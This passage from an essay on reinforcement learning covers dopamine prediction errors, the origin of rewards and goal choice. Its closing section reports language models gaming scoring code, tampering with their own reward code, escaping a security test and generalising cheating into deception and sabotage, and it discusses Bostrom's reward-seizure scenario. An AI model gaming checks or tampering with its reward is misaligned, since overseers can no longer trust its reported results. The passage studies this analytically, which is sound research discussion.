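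The difference between looking forwards and looking backwards is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a mouse hears a tone 100 times and receives sugar after 10 of them, and never receives sugar without the tone. Looking forwards, the tone leads to sugar 10% of the time. Looking backwards, the tone came before sugar 100% of the time. An animal that has stored the second number can calculate the first using Bayes' rule:

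$$P(\text{sugar} \mid \text{tone}) = P(\text{tone} \mid \text{sugar}) \times \frac{P(\text{sugar})}{P(\text{tone})} = 1 \times \frac{10}{100} = 0.1$$

Jeong and colleagues argue that looking backwards is easier, since the world is full of cues and meaningful rewards are rare. Their model also reproduces the classic results that support prediction errors. To tell the theories apart, they designed eleven tests in which the two made different predictions. Five of them went as follows:

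| What happened | Dopamine if it signals reward prediction error | Dopamine in ANCCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice new to sugar received drops at random times | Response to sugar falls slightly | Rises | Rose |
| A drop came after a longer wait | Smaller response | Larger | Larger |
| The delay from tone to sugar grew from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to tone falls | Hardly changes | No significant change |
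| The tone stopped leading to sugar | Response to tone disappears as mice stop licking | Remains | Remained |
| A second tone came while the mouse was waiting for sugar | Dips | Weaker, but still positive | Weaker, but still positive |

The first result is especially hard to explain with the standard theory. An unpredicted reward should produce the largest possible prediction error, but the dopamine response kept growing over repeated drops. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not seem to be slowly discovering that they liked sugar.

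The predictions in the second column depend on how the animal divides its experience into states, which the general theory doesn't specify. In the last test, for example, dopamine should dip if the second tone makes the mouse restart its wait and stop expecting the sugar it was already waiting for. If the mouse can keep track of two deliveries at once, the second tone signals more sugar, and there is no reason to predict a dip. Defenders of prediction errors can therefore answer many of these results by proposing a better account of what the animal believes about its situation.

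### The defence

Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, argued that a broader version of the prediction error could explain several of the apparent exceptions, but accepted that some findings need another explanation. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), including Gershman and Uchida, directly tested the backward-looking model in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They first taught mice that an odour led to a reward, then gave them additional rewards at other times. For some mice these came without warning, and for others a second odour signalled them.

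ANCCR in its original form makes the same prediction for both groups. If 100 rewards have followed the first odour and the mice then receive 100 others, the share of rewards preceded by that odour falls from 100% to 50%, whether or not something else announced the extra ones. But in the experiment, unannounced rewards reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the first odour, while announced rewards changed neither.

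Qian and colleagues explain this with prediction errors by including the time between trials. Suppose waiting is worth 0.1 and the odour raises the mouse's expectations to 0.9, which produces an error of 0.8. If rewards can also arrive during the wait, waiting becomes more valuable, say 0.4, and the odour produces an error of only 0.5. When a second odour announces the extra rewards, the mouse can attach their value to that odour instead of to the wait. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary published with the study, concluded that the results reaffirm the prediction error theory against recent challenges.

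Using licking to measure what a mouse has learned means assuming that dopamine affects licking only through learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* revisits this kind of experiment and argues that dopamine also affects the conditioned response directly. If so, a mouse might lick less because its dopamine response is smaller at that moment, and not only because it has learned a lower value.

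### Erasing a memory with rewards

In January 2026, the ANCCR group answered with *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about an old puzzle. If a tone stops leading to sugar, a mouse stops licking when it hears the tone. But if the sugar comes back, the mouse starts licking again after only a few trials, so it can't have forgotten the connection.

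ANCCR explains this easily. In this model, the mouse stores how often the tone came before sugar and updates that number only when it gets sugar. Playing the tone without sugar therefore leaves the memory unchanged. To erase it, the mouse has to get sugar without the tone. Defenders of prediction errors usually suppose that the mouse infers a change of situation. It keeps one set of values for when the tone predicts sugar and another for when it doesn't, and switches back when the sugar returns.

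Mice learned that tones A and B each led to sugar half the time. One group then heard A without sugar until they stopped licking. A second group also heard A without sugar, but still got sugar after half of the B tones. Then, after a period without any sugar, both tones predicted sugar again. The first group resumed licking to A within a few trials. The second group took as long as they had to learn A the first time, and 40% of them never resumed. When researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during the rewards that followed B, the mice retained their memory of A.

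One existing model based on prediction errors and changes of situation could explain the difference between the first two groups. In that model, the mouse infers from the continued rewards after B that its situation has not changed, so it overwrites the old value of A. The team therefore tested a third group, for which the two theories predict different results. These mice heard only A, without sugar, for five days, as the first group had, and later heard only B, which still led to sugar half the time. If the mice had protected their memory of A by inferring a new situation during the first five days, the later sessions with B should not have harmed it. According to ANCCR, the rewards after B should have erased it. When both tones led to sugar again, the mice relearned B quickly and A slowly, as ANCCR predicted.

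This is the strongest evidence so far for learning backwards, because the experiment tested a case where the rival explanation made a definite prediction that proved wrong. But it comes from the group that invented ANCCR, and other laboratories have yet to repeat it. To explain the results of Qian and colleagues, the group also had to add the assumption that mice come to treat two cues for the same reward as partly alike, so that a reward signalled by the second odour also helps preserve the memory of the first. This is plausible, and they found signs of it in both sets of data, but it gives ANCCR some of the flexibility that its supporters criticise in the prediction error theory.

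A separate finding also favours the backward-looking view. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount animals learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come a tenth as often, animals need about a tenth as many to learn, so the total learning time is unchanged. A prediction error learner with a fixed learning rate would need the same number of rewards in both cases. One could make its learning rate depend on the interval, but in ANCCR the relationship follows from how the model uses Bayes' rule.

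If ANCCR is right, the dopamine recordings will no longer support the update rule that attracted neuroscientists to reinforcement learning. Reward would still have a central role, because in this theory a reward, or another important outcome such as a shock, prompts the animal to learn what came before it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes general agreement that learning depends on differences between prediction and experience, but much controversy about how the brain computes these differences and what kinds of information they cover.

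### Why the brain signals and the choices may disagree

Many brain-imaging studies have found signals resembling reward prediction errors in people doing simple learning tasks. If Collins is right, these people may not be using slowly learned values to make their choices. She suggests the brain may compute prediction errors from what people hold in working memory. Alternatively, it may learn values in the background that have little effect on choice while a person can still remember the answers.

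In several experiments, researchers tested people well after the learning phase, without feedback, when working memory could no longer help. Collins notes that participants' choices then depended on what they had learned gradually, in line with standard reinforcement learning. A short task may therefore underestimate how much stored values influence later behaviour.

A delayed test could also separate values from habits if the experimenter controlled how often people chose each option. Suppose participants had to press two keys equally often, and one paid twice as much. A pure habit process would strengthen both responses equally, because it depends only on how often each key is pressed. If people preferred the better-paying key a day later, without remembering what either had paid, that would show they had stored something about its value.

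## Where rewards come from and whether agents pursue them

Points on a screen and drops of sugar were rewards in these experiments because the experimenters chose them. Reinforcement learning theory also takes the reward as given and describes how a learner should respond to it. This suits an engineer, who can write the reward herself, but a theory of motivation must also explain why food is much less rewarding after dinner than before, and why people work hard at things nobody pays them for. And an agent that learned from reward may not want the reward itself, just as someone whose parents praised good manners may stay polite without seeking praise.

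### Rewards that evolution would favour

A program that plays an Atari game receives its score through a separate input. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), point out that animals receive no such number from nature. An animal tastes an apple or feels the warmth of an embrace, and its brain has to work out how good that is. Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox".

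The paradox does not contradict the formal theory, in which the environment includes whatever computes the reward. But it leaves open why a brain computes one reward and not another. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed an answer. Suppose that a fitness function $F$ measures how well an animal's whole life went, and that the animal learns from a reward function $r$, which need not resemble $F$. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness, averaged over the environments $E$ in which the animal might find itself:

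$$r^* = \arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_E\big[F(h_{r,E})\big]$$

Here $h_{r,E}$ is everything that happens to an animal that learns from reward $r$ in environment $E$.

Singh and colleagues tried this with a simulated agent that used Q-learning on a grid of 36 squares. One corner had food and another had water, and the corners varied from agent to agent. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the agent was not hungry, but a meal kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions, and this one produced the fittest agents:

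| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most, and in that row thirst lowered its reward by a further 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. Penalties much above 0.04 did worse, and some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too seldom.

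An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn that it needs to drink, because Q-learning would eventually propagate the value of food back to the water. But the agent's lifetime was only 75,000 steps. The penalty for thirst built in the need to drink, which was the same in every environment, so the agent still had to learn where the water was but not that it needed it.

In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, so nothing it did then could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave a smaller penalty for being hungry beside a half-open box than for being hungry otherwise (−0.01 compared with −0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open the boxes while they were empty, which an observer would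 probably have called play, and could eat as soon as food appeared.

Singh and colleagues ran the search over reward functions and chose the measure of fitness themselves, so their results show what selection would favour, not what it has produced. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation closer to natural selection. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and reproduces or dies depending on its age and energy, without any central comparison of scores.

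The narrow range of useful thirst penalties casts some doubt on the claim in "Reward is enough" that the choice of reward matters little. Silver and colleagues were writing about much richer environments than a grid with food and water. But even in those environments, a reward is useful to an animal only if it teaches the right skills within the animal's lifetime.

### Curiosity in artificial agents

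The box-opening agents acquired something like curiosity through a search over rewards. Engineers more often write a curiosity reward by hand. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the practice to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s, which used reinforcement learning to imitate curiosity.

A simple version rewards the agent for errors in its own predictions, so that it goes where it still has something to learn. But some things are impossible to predict. Suppose an agent can either explore a corridor, where its prediction error falls from 0.8 to 0.3 over a hundred visits, or watch static on a television, where the error stays at 0.9. If the agent is rewarded for error, it will watch the static forever. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues rewarded the expected reduction in error instead. The agent then receives a total reward of 0.5 for exploring the corridor and nothing for watching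 static, and it moves on once it knows the corridor well.

Curiosity can sometimes replace a task's reward. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, most of them video games, using only prediction errors as the reward. Many of the agents scored well even though they were never rewarded for the game score. This is partly because people design games so that players who do well see new things, while those who fail return to a familiar starting point. In a natural environment such as a forest, doing well may not lead to anything new. Juechems and Summerfield add that engineers usually combine curiosity with a task reward, which leaves the origin of the task reward unexplained.

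### Bodily needs

Neither a fixed reward for food nor a fixed reward for novelty explains why the fourth helping is less welcome than the first. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the state of the body. An animal has a set point $H^*$ for a quantity such as blood sugar, and its drive $D$ is the distance between the present level and the set point. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces this distance:

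$$D(H) = |H^* - H|, \qquad r = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose the set point is 100 and a meal adds 20. For an animal at 60, the meal reduces the distance to the set point from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. For an animal at 95, the same meal raises the level to 115 and increases the distance from 5 to 15, so the reward is −10.

With this simple distance, though, the meal is worth 20 to an animal at 40 as well as to one at 60, whereas real animals work harder for food the hungrier they are. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general formula, which also covers several needs at once:

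$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

If $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive from a single need is the square of the distance. The meal is then worth $40^2 - 20^2 = 1{,}200$ to the animal at 60 and $60^2 - 40^2 = 2{,}000$ to the animal at 40.

Powers's control theory also starts from set points, but does without reward. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal can protect its set points by maximising reward, provided that it discounts the future. Writing $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$, the total reward over an endless life is

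$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The animal cannot change its starting drive $D_0$, so it can increase its total discounted reward only by keeping later drives low. Without discounting, the total depends only on the first and last drives. An animal whose drive is 40 could eat at once, reducing the drive to zero, and earn 40. It could also let the drive rise to 90 before eating enough to reduce it to zero, which earns $-50 + 90 = 40$ too, if it survives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, eating at once still earns 40, but waiting earns only 31.

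The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received alcohol after a distinctive cue every day. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but this drop disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, so they must have learned to warm themselves in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns to warm itself early because doing so prevents a larger deviation from normal temperature later.

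Some behaviour fits the theory less well. Hungry animals consume saccharin, which has no nutritional value, and they go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain has to estimate from taste how much a food will help, and can be wrong. This is reasonable for saccharin, which tastes like sugar, but a defender could say the same of any food an animal eats without needing it. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure the estimate separately. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, which applies the theory to the craving for salt, acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to observe the drive function in the brain.

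In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) doubt that drives are quantities to maximise. They regard a drive as a limit to stay within, because an animal whose body temperature is too low dies however well fed it is. They also note that explaining rewards by set points leaves the set points themselves to be explained, and the theory relies on evolution for that.

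### A repulsive cue becomes attractive

Even if bodily state changes what is rewarding, an animal might have to experience the change before it can act on it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with metal levers that slid out of a wall. One lever, which had its own sound, always appeared before a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea entered the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats could not influence the squirts. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

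After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate a severe lack of salt, a condition these rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared without any squirt. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever. Once their salt levels had recovered, the salt lever became partly repulsive again.

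Unsurprisingly, salt itself becomes rewarding to a salt-deprived rat. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that very salty water normally lowers the firing of rats' dopamine neurons, but after salt loss it produces bursts even larger than those for sugar. A model-free learner could use this change after tasting the salt, but Robinson and Berridge's rats had not yet tasted it while salt-deprived.

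Suppose training gave the salt lever a stored value of −1. An injection does not change that value, so it should still be −1 when the lever next appears. If no squirt follows, the prediction error is $0 - (-1) = 1$, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value rises to −0.9. More appearances without salt could bring it close to 0 but never above it. The rats might have lost their fear of the lever this way, but they could not have come to like it. If salt hunger multiplied the stored value, that would not make it positive either, because three times −1 is −3.

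Stored values would not explain why the lever became attractive even if "lever while short of salt" were treated as a new state with its own value. The animal would have no experience of that state, so its value would start either at some default or at the old state's value, which was negative. If the default were positive, the lever that predicted nothing should have become attractive too.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, reply that the rats must have used a model. They had learned that the lever leads to salt, and worked out what salt was worth when they saw the lever again:

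$$V(\text{lever}) = P(\text{salt} \mid \text{lever}) \times R(\text{salt}, \text{body})$$

If the probability is 1, and the drugs change the value of salt from −1 to +1, the value of the lever changes with it. This explains why the change was fast and affected only the salt lever. But an ordinary planner gets the values of outcomes from memory, and these rats had only bad memories of intense saltiness. Dayan and Berridge recognise this problem. The rats could use their model to predict that salt was coming, but they had no experience from which to predict that they would enjoy it.

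Keramati and Gutkin's rule could supply the missing value. If a rat's sodium is 20 below its set point and the expected salt would add 15, the reward is 15, even if the rat has never been short of sodium before. The brain would need an inborn way to calculate this, and would have to apply it to a taste it only expects. Earlier experiments suggest that it can. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, rats short of salt for the first time drank sour or bitter solutions that had previously contained salt but no longer did.

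The experiment therefore counts against the view that a cue attracts an animal because rewards have followed it in the past, but not against model-based reinforcement learning with an inborn reward function. The rats had learned a fact about the lever, and their bodies determined whether that fact made it attractive. The rats may have learned from the sugar lever that levers are worth nibbling, which might have made the change easier, but that would not explain why the change happened only with the salt lever.

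### Goals that people choose

The body has no set point that explains why someone wants to climb a mountain. Juechems and Summerfield think that people form new set points for things like wealth or professional status, and then pursue them much as they pursue food when hungry. For example, a school student who decides to become a lawyer can then judge each choice by whether it brings her closer to law school, without having to compare every possible career by its total future reward. Similarly, some taxi drivers go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay unusually well.

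This account needs to explain how the student chose law. In ordinary reinforcement learning, she would choose the goal with the highest expected reward. But reward cannot explain why she adopted a goal if it is defined as progress towards that goal. Juechems and Summerfield mention the influence of friends and advertising, but admit they do not know how people arrive at their goals.

Gershman suggests that people choose goals at which they expect to do better than predicted. For any goal, an agent has an estimate $\hat V$ of how much reward it will earn, with 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If it pursues the goal, it will earn $V$ on average. Gershman adds up all the prediction errors that the agent can expect along the way. With the estimate held fixed,

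$$U(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$
$$= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] - \hat V(s) = V(s) - \hat V(s)$$

The later estimates cancel in the same way as Ng, Harada and Russell's added rewards for progress.

Suppose a child can already juggle two balls, with $V$ and $\hat V$ both at 0.9. Three balls would be worth 0.6 if she practised, but she expects only 0.2. She knows she can't juggle ten, so both values are 0. The expected prediction errors are 0, 0.4 and 0, so she practises with three. Once she has mastered three balls and her estimate has caught up, the error falls to 0 and she looks for something else. An agent that maximised ordinary value would keep juggling two balls. The child would also gain nothing by pretending that every outcome is good, because raising $\hat V$ along with $V$ produces no prediction error.

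One difficulty is how the child could know that three balls are worth 0.6. If she knew, she would correct her estimate, and the surprise would be gone before she started. She has to sense, perhaps from her experience with similar skills, that she will improve, without knowing by how much. Gershman acknowledges that his proposal is not yet a practical algorithm and that researchers still have to test whether it predicts which goals people choose.

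The existing evidence fits Gershman's proposal only loosely. In one study, when an adult asked young children to fetch a pencil, they usually took one within easy reach. When the adult suggested making a game of it, they preferred one they had to jump for. People also prefer tasks at which they are improving. A reward for learning progress, like Oudeyer's, would explain both results just as well. Gershman's proposal is more distinctive in what it predicts about information. It predicts that people whose estimates are too high will avoid finding out the truth, because they can expect it to disappoint them. He points to people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test.

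Even if the proposal is right, the explanation still includes built-in reward. Gershman notes that one can always redescribe an agent that chooses its own goals as one with a single fixed reward and a more complicated state. The child who chose three balls, for example, did not choose her enjoyment of pleasant surprises.

People can use a goal as a reward almost immediately, however they arrive at it. In Molinaro and Collins (2025), *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. A correct key earned a point in some rounds and, in others, produced an abstract image that the experimenters had just labelled "goal". Participants learned from these images even though the images had no history of reward.

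People learned less well from goal images than from points, and they did worse still as the number of different goal images in a round rose from one to four. In a second experiment, which kept the number of images constant, people did better when a single feature identified all the goals, such as being filled in, than when they had to consider shape, colour and filling together. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people first hold the goal in working memory and later reduce it to a simple rule, which frees their memory for learning the keys. Some participants may also have found points more motivating than fractals, but that would not explain why they did better with the single-feature rule.

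These experiments complicate the dispute between Loosemore and his critics over how much adding memory contributes to a system that already has a reward. The participants needed memory to have a reward at all, since without it one fractal was no better than another.

### Whether motivation is more than reward learning

Psychologists disagree about whether a reward function of this kind could replace their usual explanations of motivation. Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach criticise explaining behaviour by a need or motive whose workings nobody has specified. Saying that a student practises the piano because she has a need for competence may only redescribe her practising. Murayama and Jach would rather explain such behaviour by the mental computations that produce it, including learning from internal rewards such as the satisfaction of finding something out.

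Sheldon and Ryan (2025), in *Beyond reductionism*, answer that this is not enough to explain what energises human behaviour. Ryan is one of the founders of self-determination theory, which holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and good relationships with others. He and Sheldon argue that an explanation must consider "what people are trying to do", and that Murayama and Jach rely on such higher-level ideas without naming them.

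Molinaro and Collins's experiments give some support to both sides. A researcher who recorded the pictures, keys and fractals could not have said which outcomes were rewarding without knowing which fractal the participants were trying to reach. But a hypothesis about working memory predicted the effect of the number of goals, and knowing only that the participants wanted to reach the goal would not have been enough to predict it.

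The two kinds of explanation compete only if they make different predictions. Gershman's formula could be read as a theory of what the need for competence consists of, in which case it would explain the need rather than replace it. Sheldon and Ryan would have a stronger case if, say, people who felt controlled by others gave up sooner on tasks that offered the same expected progress and reward. Murayama and Jach could then add autonomy to the reward function, but the idea would come from the theory they hoped to replace.

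### Whether a rewarded agent wants reward

Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a reinforcement learning agent has one constant final goal, to maximise future reward. He concluded that a sufficiently capable agent would probably take control of the reward signal. Loosemore dismissed such scenarios because he thought nobody could build such an agent. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed the premise that the agent would want reward.

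Turner's argument is clearest for policy-gradient methods, in which reward only sets how much to strengthen past actions. The agent need not observe the reward or have any concept of it. Breeding the best herding dogs of each generation produces dogs that like chasing sheep, not dogs that care about the breeder's standards. Similarly, a robot rewarded for putting bottles in a bin may develop a tendency to put bottles in bins.

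Suppose the robot could also earn a huge reward by altering the counter that records the bottles. Altering it would be the best policy by the measure used in training, but training strengthens only what the robot tries. If it has a one-in-a-billion chance of trying this on any step and trains for a million steps, the chance that it ever does so is about 0.1%. A 1954 experiment on rats is consistent with this. James Olds and Peter Milner found that once rats had pressed a lever that sent a current into certain parts of their brains, they pressed it over and over. Nothing suggests that the rats had been looking for such a lever beforehand.

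A 2022 experiment showed that an agent can learn to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still jump over obstacles, but it used that skill to reach a place that no longer brought any reward.

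Turner's argument applies less well to agents that plan. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching for positions with a high predicted chance of winning, and Bostrom had in mind agents that learn such predictions. A planner with an accurate model of its own reward sensor could work out that tampering would increase its reward without trying it. Its predictions can still be wrong in the way the coin-seeking agent was, so it may learn to value the wall if the coin has always been beside it.

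The newest evidence comes from language models, which developers usually train with methods related to the policy gradient. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case, where the model was supposed to speed up a program, it found and returned the answer that the scoring code had already calculated, and interfered with the timing. In August 2026 METR concluded that agents that had broken out of a security test seemed more focused on how the test's scorer worked than on stealing the answers.

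These models were not learning from the scores they were trying to get, so their behaviour reflects earlier training. This is compatible with Turner's view. If cheating sometimes earned reward during that training, the training would have strengthened it, and the result could be a general tendency to make checks pass. But that tendency is much closer to wanting reward than a fondness for bottles is, and readers who found Turner's argument reassuring would not have expected it.

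A more demanding test is whether a model pursues reward in ways that training never rewarded. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic rewarded a model for increasingly serious ways of gaming its tasks, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had never been trained to change. The model changed the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, whereas a version without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. Such changes were rare, and the researchers had designed the training to encourage gaming, but the result shows that a model trained to game its tasks can go on to tamper with its own reward.

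Another Anthropic experiment, from November 2025, supports Turner's claim that reward alone does not fix the goal. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and sabotage in unrelated situations. When the training instructions permitted cheating, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Training rewarded the same cheating in both cases. The instructions changed what the model had reason to think it was doing, which is close to the factor that Sheldon and Ryan consider essential in people.

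Researchers could adapt Adams and Dickinson's test with spoiled food to separate a desire for the score from a habit of passing checks. They could tell a model that has learned to cheat that nobody will record the score this time, and that the user only needs a program that works. A model that wanted the score would then have no reason to cheat, while one that had only acquired the habit would cheat as before, like the overtrained rats that kept pressing for pellets they no longer wanted. The test would work only if the model believed the researchers.
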